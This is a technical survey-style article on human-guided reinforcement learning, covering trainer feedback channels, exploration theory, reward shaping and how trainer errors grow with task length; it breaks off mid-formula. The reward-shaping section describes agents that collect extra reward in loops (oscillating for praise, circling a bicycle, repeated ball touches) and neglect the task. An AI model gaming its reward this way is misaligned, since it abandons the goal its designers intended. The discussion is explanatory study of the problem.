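# Limits of human-guided reinforcement learning on complex tasks: trainer fatigue, trainer error and task scale

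## How people guide a learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher. In human-guided reinforcement learning, a person called the trainer can help by rating the program's behaviour, comparing two of its attempts, showing it how to do the task, or taking over the controls when it goes wrong. Researchers add this help because unaided trial and error is slow and, on some tasks, seems to make no progress. It is less clear how much this help can achieve. Trainers make mistakes and get tired, and some tasks may be too long, or too hard to judge, for even a rested and careful trainer to guide the program through them.

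### A robot arm and a plug

*Leveraging Demonstrations for Deep Reinforcement Learning on Robotics Problems with Sparse Rewards* (Vecerik, Hester and colleagues, 2017) describes a task in which a simulated robot arm with seven joints must push a plug into a socket. The agent is the learning system, here the program that moves the arm. About six times a second, it receives a description of its situation (joint positions and speeds, the forces on the joints, and where the plug and socket are) and responds with an action, which sets a speed for each joint. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. An episode is one attempt at the task. Episodes here last at most five seconds, so the horizon, the number of decisions per episode, is about 30. The reward is +10 when the plug comes within a small tolerance of its goal at the bottom of the socket, and 0 otherwise.

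The agent tries to find a policy that maximizes the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where each r is the reward after one decision and γ is a number just below 1 that makes early reward count for slightly more than late reward. Many algorithms keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows from taking action a in situation s. After each step, the algorithm moves that estimate slightly towards r + γQ(s′, a′), which is the reward from that step plus the discounted estimate for the next situation and action. A successful insertion therefore first raises the estimate for the final push, and later updates raise the estimates for the movements before it, back to the start of the episode.

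This machinery needs a success to work from. A beginner explores by adding random variation to its movements, and an arm that moves at random almost never seats a plug. Until it does, every reward is 0 and the estimates for all movements settle near the same value. An attempt that ends a millimetre from success scores exactly as much as one that leaves the arm pointing at the ceiling, so the agent has no way to tell its better failures from its worse ones. A reward of this kind, which arrives only rarely and typically only when the whole task succeeds, is a sparse reward. (How long a learner must wait for its first lucky success, and how steeply the wait grows with the horizon, is the subject of the combination-lock argument in the next section.)

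Vecerik and colleagues first rewarded a robot arm simply for moving a plug closer to its goal position in the socket. The arm learned to press the plug against the outside of the socket, which is close to the goal in a straight line, but doesn't get the plug in. A two-stage reward worked after careful tuning. As an alternative, they had a person perform the insertion and put the recordings into the agent's memory. For one of the tasks, inserting a flexible clip, a single recording was enough. This surprised them because only one step in each recording carries any reward.

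### Four channels of guidance

Evaluative feedback requires the least skill from the trainer, who watches the agent and signals "good" or "bad", usually with two keys. The trainer has to recognise good behaviour but need not be able to produce it. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, compare this to a sports coach who could never match the athlete. Algorithms interpret the key presses differently. Some treat them as reward, say +0.5 or −0.5, and run ordinary reinforcement learning on it. Knox and Stone (2009) introduced another approach, TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. TAMER fits a model that predicts the trainer's response to each action, and the agent takes the action with the best prediction. The agent doesn't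 plan ahead, on the assumption that the trainer has already done so. For example, a person can praise a movement towards the socket's opening long before any plug goes in.

The trainer has to watch the agent continuously as it acts, and the feedback always arrives late. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, put the usual delay at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. At six decisions a second, the arm has made one to five more moves by then, so the software has to guess which move the feedback was meant for.

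With preference comparisons the trainer no longer has to keep up. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better; "equal" and "can't tell" were also allowed answers. The answers train a reward model, a network that assigns a reward to each step. If R(A) and R(B) are its totals for the two clips, the model predicts that the person will choose A with probability

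exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)).

If two clips have equal total predicted reward, the model gives each a 50 per cent chance of being preferred, and a lead of one point raises a clip's chance to 73 per cent. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the recorded choices. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10 per cent chance that any answer is random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the difference is obvious. The agent then practises against the reward model for as long as it needs, while the person occasionally answers a question, which takes three to five seconds. As with key presses, the trainer only has to recognise good behaviour. Longer clips each provide more information, but beyond a certain length, the time needed to judge a clip grows in proportion to its length.

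Demonstrations require a trainer who can do the task. For the plug, a person held a real arm by the wrist and moved it through the insertion while the simulated arm copied the motion. An agent can learn from such a recording in two ways. Behaviour cloning treats each recorded action as the correct answer for its situation and trains the policy to reproduce it by supervised learning, without using a reward. Vecerik and colleagues instead loaded the recordings into the replay buffer, the store of past steps from which the algorithm keeps relearning, and used the reward to determine which recorded behaviour the agent kept. The resulting agents usually inserted the object in a half to a quarter of the steps the human had taken, whereas pure copying does not train an agent to be faster than its trainer. The trainer finishes before the agent starts practising. Not every task allows demonstrations,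 though. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) points to robots that are awkward for a person to operate and tasks for which skilled people are scarce.

A demonstration also covers only the situations a competent person gets into, and a learner's mistakes soon lead it into others. In DAgger, an older imitation method, the expert supplies the right action in situations the learner reaches, while a weighted random choice at each moment decides whether the machine carries out the expert's action or the learner's. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) objected in *HG-DAgger* that people steer badly when control keeps switching between them and the learner. In their human-gated version, the learner drives until the person sees trouble. The person then takes over, brings the car back to safety and returns control. Only the person's actions during those takeovers become new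 training targets.

Such takeovers, or interventions, can also provide data for reinforcement learning. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a robot-training system in which an operator corrects the arm with a 3D mouse. The system keeps two replay buffers, one that starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations and one for the agent's own experience, and draws half of every training batch from each. It adds corrections to both buffers but the agent's own steps only to the second. Intervening is demanding because the trainer must be able to do the task and notice trouble in time to prevent it. Luo and colleagues warn against repeatedly taking over for long stretches and finishing the task, because the agent then overestimates how well its situation will turn out.

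These channels can be combined. For instance, *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) turns each takeover into a set of preference labels over the states the agent was heading for. It assumes that the expert always knows the right correction.

### From Tetris to assembly work

Knox and Stone tested TAMER with nine trainers on Tetris and nineteen on Mountain Car, in which a simulated car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Their agents used simple linear models over features the designers picked by hand. Three papers from 2017 moved the field to larger problems. MacGlashan and colleagues found that people judge an action relative to what the agent usually does. They based COACH on this finding and used it to teach a wheeled robot five behaviours. Christiano and colleagues trained agents on simulated robots and Atari games from preference comparisons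 alone. In Deep TAMER, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) replaced TAMER's linear model with a deep network, so that trainers could teach an agent the Atari game Bowling from the screen image. Preference comparisons later became the standard way to tune language models, so much so that many people use "reinforcement learning from human feedback" to mean only comparisons, as Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) observe in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*.

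Robotics took a different approach because practice on a real machine is slow and can break things. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes the progression from interactive imitation, which cannot improve by trial and error, to SERL, which learns from demonstrations and practice, and then to HIL-SERL, which adds live corrections. The method has stayed fairly stable since, and the experiments in *ReF-HIL* (2026) still begin with 20 demonstrations and continue with corrections by 3D mouse. Current work differs more in how the agent learns from an operator's takeover. HIL-SERL stores the takeover as experience, while *OHP-RL* (2026) uses it as a reference signal that directly shapes the policy update, partly because the operator's correction may be poor.

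### Faster, harder or better

Three claims about guidance often appear together: that it makes learning faster, that it makes harder tasks learnable, and that it makes the final policy better. For example, Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013), in *Teaching Agents with Human Feedback*, credit human knowledge with improving the "speed and final result" of learning. Each claim needs different evidence. On a graph of performance against practice, faster learning means that the guided agent's curve rises sooner than the unguided agent's, and a better final policy means that it levels off higher. Guidance makes a task learnable if the guided curve rises while the unguided one stays flat.

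In Tetris, agents trained with TAMER learned faster than the strongest unguided programs but ended up playing far worse. By their third game, the guided agents cleared about 66 lines on average. The unguided programs learned nothing in their first hundred games or more, but eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines. Knox and Stone had expected something like this, since a TAMER agent never sees the game's score and can be only as good as the information its trainer provides. They also expected guidance to let agents learn "in more complex domains" than unguided agents can manage, but said their experiments tested only the other benefits they expected.

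Whether guidance makes an agent "better" also depends on what the agent is compared with. In Deep TAMER, six of nine trainers produced Bowling agents that outscored them. That shows a person can teach beyond their own playing ability, but not that guidance beats unguided learning. On that second question, Warnell and colleagues report that the standard unguided methods failed in the 15 minutes the trainers had, which by itself is evidence only about speed. They also report that these methods still had no successful policy after 50 to 100 million steps, which comes much closer to showing that guidance made the task learnable.

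A flat learning curve is evidence that an agent can't learn a task, but perhaps never proof, because the curve might rise later. Luo and colleagues offer a practical limit: the number of attempts a learner needs grows with the number of possible situations and actions and with the horizon, until training on a real robot is no longer feasible. On this view, "learnable" always means learnable within some budget, so a large enough speed-up can make a previously unlearnable task learnable.

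### Error, fatigue, scale and effort

Trainer error is guidance that departs from what would best improve the agent. It may be random, like the stray answers that Christiano and colleagues allow for, or systematic, as when a demonstrator always takes a detour. Random errors tend to cancel out over many judgements, but the agent learns systematic ones.

Trainer fatigue is a decline in the amount or quality of guidance that comes from time spent giving it. Trainers may also give less feedback for other reasons, so a falling count of key presses is not enough to identify fatigue. Most of the Tetris trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, but they said they did not think they could make the agent play any better. MacGlashan and colleagues similarly note that when feedback tapered off in earlier studies, the trainers may have been tired or the agent may have needed less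 correction.

Task scale is how demanding a task or training run is. It covers the horizon, the number of possible situations, how many agents one person supervises and how hard the result is to judge. A task can be demanding in one of these ways and not in others. Inserting a plug takes little time and anyone can see whether it worked, while an expert may need an hour to check a long written answer.

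Researchers count the trainer's effort in minutes, in labels (single judgements or recorded actions) or, for interventions, as an intervention rate. The amounts in some of the works above give a sense of the range:

| Work | Guidance per task | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Warnell and colleagues | about 1,000 good/bad signals | 15 minutes |
| Christiano and colleagues | 700 comparisons (most simulated robots) or 5,500 (Atari) | 30 minutes to 5 hours |
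| Vecerik and colleagues | 100 demonstrations | 10 to 15 minutes |
| Luo and colleagues | 20 to 30 demonstrations, then mostly live corrections | 1 to 6 hours of robot training |

The number of labels is a poor measure for comparing the effort that different channels require. Kelly and colleagues started their driving agents on 10,000 expert labels, but each was one steering and speed command at one instant, which is far less work than a considered choice between two clips. Even within a channel, the labels that are easiest to give may not keep the total effort of training lowest. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes good/bad ratings as quick to give but so coarse that the agent needs more of them. It also lists time per query and cognitive load, the mental strain on the person, as measures of effort.

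The intervention rate is the share of an agent's steps during which a person is in control. Luo and colleagues compute it for each episode and average it over 20 episodes. They take a rate that falls towards zero as a sign that the agent can manage alone. The rate can greatly understate the trainer's effort because it leaves out time spent watching. For example, an operator who sits beside a robot for two hours, ready to grab the mouse but never needing to, has an intervention rate of zero.

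## How much searching guidance can save: the theory

The combination lock is the standard example of a task that random trial and error fails to solve. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) describes a version in which the agent moves along a chain of situations, with two possible actions in each. One action takes it to the next situation, and the other sends it to a dead end, where it stays until the attempt is over. The only reward comes at the end of the chain, and the agent isn't told in advance which action is right in each situation.

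Suppose the chain has 20 links. An agent that acts at random gets through with probability 1/2²⁰, so it needs about a million attempts on average to get its first reward. At five seconds an attempt, the length of a plug-insertion episode, this takes two months of continuous practice. Every extra link doubles the time, so 30 links take about 170 years. Inserting the plug also takes about 30 decisions, but it is much easier than getting through a 30-link chain, because many slightly different movements seat the plug and the arm can often recover from a bad one.

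A single correct demonstration removes the search, since the agent only has to repeat the 20 recorded actions. With step-by-step feedback, the trainer makes 20 judgements, one per link. The agent tries an action at each link and the trainer signals "good" or "bad". Because there are only two actions, either signal identifies the right one. The agent has to start again after each bad guess, which happens at about half the links, so it opens the lock in about 11 attempts on average and 21 at most. Twenty is the smallest number of yes/no answers that can always identify the code, because there are 2²⁰ possible codes and each answer can at best halve the number that remain.

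Guidance saves searching because the feedback arrives before the end of the chain. A trainer who only reported whether the whole attempt succeeded would repeat the task's own reward and save nothing. A comparison between two failed attempts helps only if the trainer can see which one got further. All these counts also assume that the trainer is never wrong.

Whitehead (1991) proved an early result of this kind in *A Complexity Analysis of Cooperative Mechanisms in Reinforcement Learning*. He studied Q-learning, the method of updating reward estimates described above, in tasks where only the goal carries a reward and every estimate starts at zero, so the agent wanders at random until its first success. If a random move is more likely to lead away from the goal than towards it, the expected search time grows exponentially with the greatest possible distance from the goal. Whitehead thought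 this imbalance was common. For example, a robot that fits engine parts together at random will mostly make useless or harmful moves. Even if only 55 per cent of the moves that change the distance increase it, each extra unit of distance multiplies the expected search time by about 1.2, and 20 extra units multiply it by about 55.

Whitehead then added a critic who sometimes tells the agent whether its last action was the best one. With the critic, the search time grows at most in proportion to the number of states (the possible situations). The bound is also inversely proportional to how often the critic responds, so it is ten times higher for a critic who comments on one action in ten than for one who comments on every action. Infrequent feedback therefore slows the agent down but doesn't make the search time grow exponentially again. If the agent can also return quickly to the place where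 it received the feedback, by undoing its move or starting again, the search time depends only on the length of the solution.

### Naive and systematic exploration

Whitehead compared learning with a critic against an agent that explores poorly. Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a simple change to the task's representation or to the initial estimates removes the exponential search time. One such change is to give the agent a reward of −1 for every action. The estimated value of each action it tries then falls below zero while untried actions stay at zero, so the agent prefers untried actions without anyone telling it where the goal is. In a task with n states, where actions have fixed outcomes and the agent can get from any state to any other, it needs at most on the order of n³ steps to reach the goal.

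An agent can do better still by keeping a map. In *Exploration with and without a Map* (1993), Koenig and Simmons constructed a task in which plain Q-learning keeps going back through parts it has already explored. With 101 states, it can take 62,475 steps or more, while an agent that uses a map to go straight to the next untried action takes at most 3,974. Even so, no method that starts without information can guarantee fewer than order n³ steps across all possible tasks.

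An agent that records every situation it has seen and every action it has tried there can open the 20-link lock in at most 21 attempts, and about 11 on average. On each attempt it goes directly to the furthest link it knows and tries an action it hasn't tried there. A wrong guess lands it in the dead end and uses up one attempt. A trainer judging every step wouldn't reduce these numbers, because a trainer who says "bad" only tells the agent what it can already see from landing in the dead end. A demonstration still helps, but it saves about ten attempts instead of a million.

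If actions have partly random outcomes, the agent must try each of them several times. The usual method, called optimism, adds a bonus to the agent's estimate for any action it has rarely tried, and the bonus shrinks as the agent tries that action more. Foster and Rakhlin prove that, with finitely many states, optimism keeps the number of samples needed for learning polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and steps, meaning that it grows like a fixed power of each. Agarwal, Henaff and colleagues (2020) report in *PC-PG* that Q-learning with occasional random actions and standard policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly towards higher reward, can both need a number of samples exponential in the horizon, while methods that explore systematically do not.

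So the million-to-one saving is only over naive exploration. It still matters in practice, because much applied work relies on naive exploration. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) observe in *Unpacking Reward Shaping* that practitioners often skip dedicated exploration methods and put their knowledge of the task into the reward. They suggest this is likely because even the best general-purpose exploration method must, in the worst case, visit every state at least once, and a real task can have far too many states for that.

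Camera images make the problem worse. Keeping a record works only if the agent can recognise places it has been, and a robot's camera almost never produces exactly the same picture twice. Suppose that each link of the lock, and the dead end, can appear as any of an enormous number of pictures, with nothing in a picture to tell a newcomer which kind it is. Li (2026) uses a lock of this type in *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with μ-Resets* and explains that it is hard because almost every picture is new to the agent, so watching where its actions lead reveals essentially nothing about which actions are right. Only the final reward reveals that, so the agent has to guess whole sequences again, however systematically it explores. A trainer who recognises what the pictures show can still open this lock with 20 judgements or one demonstration, so here guidance does save about a million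 attempts.

Real images have structure that can help an agent learn. Two pictures of a plug beside a socket look alike, and a network can learn to treat them alike. Foster and Rakhlin give algorithms that explore efficiently when a few underlying features determine how a large task behaves. They also show that some such structure is necessary, because without it an agent can need impractically many attempts even when its candidate models include the correct one.

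### Adding reward without changing the goal

A trainer can also help by adding reward along the way, which researchers call reward shaping. The danger is that the agent learns to collect the extra reward and neglects the task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this. Someone first assigns every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might be higher the closer the plug is to the socket. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the task's reward plus

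F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ discounts later reward, as before. The agent gains when it moves to a state of higher potential and pays when it moves back. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* puts the difference from ordinary shaping simply: potential-based rewards pay for improvement, whereas direct shaping pays for the current state.

The best policy stays the same because the extra rewards cancel. Over an attempt that visits states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted total of the extra reward is

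(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

Each potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so if the potential is zero wherever an attempt ends, only −Φ(s₀) is left. That number depends only on where the agent started, so it shifts every policy's total by the same amount and doesn't change their ranking. According to the abstract of *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, adding rewards by any other formula may make a worse policy look best, unless one assumes more about the task.

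The added reward can nevertheless make learning much faster. The ideal potential for each state is its true value, the total reward that the best policy can still earn from there. With that potential, the best action in any state earns zero on average and every worse action earns less, so the agent can choose well by looking one step ahead. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping with a potential leads to the same updates as starting the agent's estimates at that potential. The potential therefore works as a first guess about which states are promising. If the guess is bad, such as a high potential in a dead end, the best policy stays the same, but the agent is drawn to the dead end until experience corrects its estimates.

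A person's approval usually doesn't have this form. Suppose the arm starts ten steps from the socket, inserting the plug earns 10, and the trainer gives +1 for each step towards the socket and nothing for a step back. With γ = 0.99 and no time limit, going straight in earns about 19 in discounted reward. Moving one step forward and one step back forever earns about 50, so an agent that treats praise as reward should never insert the plug. If the trainer also took away a point for each step back, the same loop would earn about half a point.

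Designers have made the same mistake with rewards they wrote themselves. Teaching slides from Brown University (2024) describe a bicycle-riding agent with an extra reward for staying balanced. If turning towards its destination risks a fall, its best policy may be to ride in circles. A robot footballer rewarded for getting the ball has a similar problem, because repeated touches can earn more than a goal. Ng and colleagues traced well-known failures of this sort to rewards that don't come from a potential.

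A TAMER agent, for instance, avoids this problem. It has no incentive to collect praise in a loop, because it considers only the predicted response to its next action. Another difficulty is that trainers judge an agent against its usual behaviour, so the same step may earn praise early in training and nothing later. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that the classical guarantee applies to a potential that stays fixed, while human feedback shifts during training.

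### How much good guidance saves

Ng and colleagues' theorem concerns which policy is best, and by itself gives no figure for the time saved. Gupta and colleagues sought such a figure for an agent that already explores systematically. Their agent receives a rough guess Ṽ(s) of each state's true value V*(s), and the guess must satisfy V*(s) ≤ βṼ(s) in every state for some number β of at least 1. A small β means the guess never falls far below the true value. The agent uses the guess to scale its exploration bonuses, so that it explores unpromising states less. It also caps its estimate of each state's value at βṼ(s).

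The ceiling lets the agent ignore parts of the task. Suppose the agent stands at a fork from which the best route earns 0.8, and the guess for the left-hand corridor is 0.2. If β is 2, the corridor can be worth at most 0.4, and the agent stops taking it after enough visits to the fork to confirm where the turning leads. It then ignores every state that it could reach only through that corridor. If β is 5, the ceiling is 1.0 and the agent has to explore the corridor. The condition must hold in every state, so one badly undervalued state can raise β for the whole task and prevent pruning elsewhere.

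Gupta and colleagues prove a bound on regret, the total reward an agent loses while learning compared with the best policy. The bound's main term grows with the number of states that the shaping guess fails to rule out, rather than the total number of states. In their example, a maze with the agent in the middle and the goal on one side, good shaping halves the space worth exploring. The proof assumes that the number of states is finite, that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the agent can reach each state at only one particular step of an attempt.

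They checked the result in small simulated mazes, using randomly distorted true values as the guesses. No human trainers took part. Shaping reduced regret in all three mazes, most clearly in the one with a long irrelevant corridor, and much less in the one with a single corridor, where there was little to rule out. Moderate distortion (a β of 1.2 or 1.5) made little difference, but very large β values hurt performance, especially where only a few paths led to the goal. The agent could tolerate much worse guesses in an open grid, presumably because it had other routes to the goal.

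For demonstrations, *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) gives a similar kind of result. The agent first learns a policy by behaviour cloning. It then practises with the task's reward, minus a penalty for straying from the copied policy. With N demonstrations, the number of practice episodes it needs to get within ε of the best possible score is at most of the order of

H⁶S³A² / (Nε²),

ignoring logarithmic factors, where H is the horizon, S the number of states and A the number of actions. Doubling the number of demonstrations therefore halves the bound on practice. This is a far smaller saving than in the lock because the comparison is with systematic exploration, which already avoids exponential search.

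The assumptions are fairly strong. The demonstrator's policy must be within ε/2 of the best score, and all the demonstrations must come from that one unchanging policy. The formula covers tasks with finitely many states. For tasks whose behaviour is linear in known features, a second version uses the number of features instead of the number of states. The same rate holds when the agent learns its reward from preference comparisons, as long as there are enough comparisons and demonstrations and the demonstrator is within ε/15 of the best score. The comparisons may be noisy, but they must follow a known rule that makes the better attempt more likely to be preferred.

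### Help that doesn't help

Some kinds of assistance that look powerful save little in the worst case, including letting the agent start in useful places. A trainer might put the plug just above the socket, let the arm learn the final push, and then move the starting point further back. Li asks whether this approach always works if the agent can start from a good spread of states, meaning that no policy reaches any state more than four times as often as the agent starts there.

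Li constructs tasks in which the number of attempts still grows exponentially with the horizon, even though the agent can restart partway through and its set of candidate policies includes the best one. Each task combines a lock that shows the agent pictures instead of recognisable states with a second lock that hides the evidence of which actions are right. If the agent restarts in the second half of the task, the reward is ½ or 0 equally often whatever it does. If it restarts in the first half, after the first step, the rewards differ only if it gets every remaining action that matters right. Working backwards fails because the agent gets no partial credit for the later steps.

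A stronger condition on the restarts helps somewhat. If they provide good coverage of the states that can follow from any single action, the number of attempts grows exponentially with the square root of the horizon, so quadrupling the horizon only doubles the exponent. Li proves that this rate is essentially the best possible, so even the stronger condition doesn't make long tasks easy. But restarts only determine where an agent begins. The best policy in Li's tasks is a fixed sequence of actions, and one correct demonstration of it would be enough.

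Even information about actions can be useless if the agent can't represent the expert's policy. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers an agent that can ask for the expert's estimate of future reward for any action in any state, which is far more than a human trainer could provide. These estimates can reduce the practice the agent needs if it could adopt the expert's policy itself, but otherwise they give no better worst-case guarantee than practice without an expert. For example, a person who guides a robot by sight may be following a rule that a robot without a camera can't copy.

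### From worst cases to real tasks

A worst-case guarantee has to cover the hardest task in its class, so it can be far too pessimistic about an easy one. The 20-link lock has 22 states, two actions and 20 steps, which makes H⁶S³A² about 2.7 trillion, but an agent with a good record opens the lock in 21 attempts. The formula is more useful for showing how the bound changes with the number of demonstrations than for predicting how many episodes a robot will need. A proof of hardness, by contrast, only has to show that some tasks in the class are hard. Li's construction proves that some tasks stay hard even with restarts, but fitting a plug into a socket may be nothing like them.

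Some measures come closer to practice. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) ran two standard deep-learning agents on a collection of tasks and compared how much training they needed with the predictions of various bounds. The most accurate bounds used the "effective horizon", which is roughly how far ahead an agent must search before random play from that point is enough to reveal the best next action. In a combination lock, the agent must search almost to the end, whereas many ordinary tasks give useful hints much earlier. These bounds predicted how much training each agent needed about as well as the other agent's results did. They also accounted for the effects of shaped rewards and of starting from a pretrained policy, which suggests that guidance helps such agents partly by reducing how far ahead they must search.

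It is still hard to tell from theory how much guidance will help a given robot. Foster and Rakhlin say it is unclear how much deliberate exploration matters in practice, and in which domains, particularly now that many systems start from powerful pretrained models. If random variation in the robot's actions already produces occasional successes, guidance may only make them happen sooner. If it produces none in the available time, a few demonstrations could determine whether the robot learns at all.

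These results also measure the agent's effort much more carefully than the trainer's. They count attempts, steps or lost reward, but not the time the trainer spends watching. Whitehead's critic is always right and is as likely to respond on the millionth step as on the first.

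## How trainer errors grow with the length of the task: the theory

The agent proposes an action for every link before it moves, the trainer judges each proposal "good" or "bad", and the agent follows the path that these judgements imply. A trainer who is never wrong can open the 20-link lock with 20 judgements. If each judgement has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, all 20 are right with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent, so the agent ends up in the dead end about seven times out of eight.

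Asking the trainer about each link more than once reduces errors. If the trainer judges each link three times and the agent goes with the majority, the majority is wrong only when at least two of the three answers are wrong. The probability of this is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8 per cent, and the chance of a fully correct path rises to about 57 per cent.

| Judgements per link | Chance of a correct path, 20 links | Chance of a correct path, 40 links |
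|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 57% | 32% |
| 5 | 84% | 71% |
| 7 | 95% | 90% |

The number of judgements needed per link grows slowly with the length of the chain. For 1,000 links, 15 judgements per link give a correct path 97 per cent of the time. If the trainer's mistakes are independent, a long task therefore takes more judgements to teach, but it can still be taught.

Asking more questions only works if the trainer's errors are independent from one answer to the next. Suppose the trainer misreads two particular links and always gives the same wrong answer there. The trainer is still wrong 10 per cent of the time, but the path is never correct, and further questions only make the agent more confident in the two wrong actions. A second trainer helps only if that person misreads different links. Studies with participants are needed to measure how much of real trainers' error is repeated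 in this way.

### The price of a wrong label

In preference comparisons, often neither answer is clearly right. Suppose careful trainers would choose clip A over clip B 55 per cent of the time, but mistakes reverse a random 30 per cent of their answers. Clip A then wins 0.55 × 0.7 + 0.45 × 0.3 = 52 per cent of the time, so its lead shrinks from ten percentage points to four. In general, random reversals at rate e multiply the lead by 1 − 2e, because each reversal takes a vote from one clip and gives it to the other.

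The random variation in an average of n answers shrinks only as 1/√n. To detect a lead that is 1 − 2e times as large, the agent needs

1 / (1 − 2e)²

times as many answers. This comes to about 1.6 times as many at an error rate of 10 per cent, 6 times at 30 per cent and 25 times at 40 per cent. At 50 per cent the answers contain no information.

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) proves a guarantee of this form for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The limit on the gap between the trained policy and the best one is proportional to √(d/n) / (1 − 2e), where d is the number of adjustable parameters. For each comparison, the method calculates the training loss (the penalty for a poor prediction) for both the recorded answer and its reverse. It multiplies the first loss by 1 − e, subtracts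 e times the second, and divides the result by 1 − 2e. Averaged over the random reversals, this equals the loss that error-free answers would have given.

The proof assumes that reversals are random and equally likely for every comparison, and that the agent knows their rate. In practice, Chowdhury and colleagues choose the rate by testing several values. Real trainers probably make more mistakes on close comparisons, and this kind of correction cannot remove a bias that all trainers share. The formula also suits close comparisons better than clear-cut ones. In the lock, a perfect trainer needs to give one answer per link, but an error rate of 10 per cent raises this to seven answers per link for a 95 per cent chance of success. The factor 1/(1 − 2e)² does not, however, depend on the horizon.

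### How copying errors compound

With demonstrations, by contrast, errors can grow with the horizon H even if the trainer never makes a mistake, because a behaviour-cloned policy copies the expert imperfectly. Let ε be the probability that the policy departs from the expert's action in a situation the expert would reach. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) explain the effect in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*. The first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). In the worst case, the agent cannot recover because the demonstrations contain nothing like its new situation, and it loses the reward for all H − t + 1 remaining steps. Summed over the episode, the expected loss is at most H²ε.

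One factor of H comes from the number of chances to make a mistake and the other from the number of steps that a mistake can spoil. If ε is 0.1 per cent, the agent loses 4.9 steps on average in a 100-step task and 18.8 in a 200-step task. If each mistake spoiled only its own step, the losses would be 0.1 and 0.2 steps.

DAgger addresses the second factor, because its expert also labels the situations that the learner's mistakes lead to. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, add each round of labels to all the earlier data and train again. Their simplest version, in which the expert chooses actions only in the first round, often worked best in practice. After enough rounds, the limit on the learner's loss becomes roughly uHε, where ε is the error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches and u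 is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the expert takes over immediately. If the expert can always repair a mistake with a loss of at most five steps, the learner loses at most about half a step on a 100-step task with the same error rate.

Researchers call a task recoverable when u is small. Driving on a wide, empty road is recoverable, since a competent driver can correct a bad turn of the wheel within seconds. The combination lock is not recoverable, because one wrong action loses the whole reward, so u can be as large as H. *How to Guide Your Learner* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) notes that tasks where mistakes are dangerous are often not recoverable. It proposes that the expert take over before the learner carries out an action that would lose more future reward than a set threshold. This avoids the dependence on the squared horizon if large losses are rare enough,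 but someone has to estimate those losses. If the threshold is zero, the expert is in control all the time and the method reduces to behaviour cloning.

Without recoverability, asking the expert during training may not help. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that for any learner there is some task with S states and H steps on which the learner falls about SH²/N short of the expert after N expert episodes. This holds even if the expert always acts the same way and the learner may ask about every situation it visits. Behaviour cloning already achieves this rate, so DAgger cannot do better in the worst case. The hard tasks contain situations that the learner never met in training. It doesn't know what the expert would do there or where its own actions would lead, so it cannot work out how to recover.

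Knowing where actions lead helps an agent limit how its errors grow. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, compare the problem to driving off the road, where a driver has to know how the car will respond in order to return. With a perfect model of the task, the agent's error bound grows with H^1.5 instead of H², where H is the number of steps, and they prove that no method can improve on this growth rate in general. At 100 steps, H^1.5 is a tenth of H².

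### When long demonstrations are no harder to copy

The squared horizon is too pessimistic for many practical systems. The older argument bounds the chance that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in an episode by adding up the chances at each step, which gives Hε and so grows with the horizon. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) bounds this chance directly for whole episodes. A candidate policy that would depart from the expert somewhere in most episodes also fails to match most of the recorded demonstrations, so training can reject it however long the episodes are. The chance is the same whether the learner or the expert chooses the actions, because both face the same situations until the first departure.

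The training has to use the logarithmic loss, log(1/p), where p is the probability that the policy gives to the expert's recorded action. With n demonstrations, the learner then falls short of the expert by at most

8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

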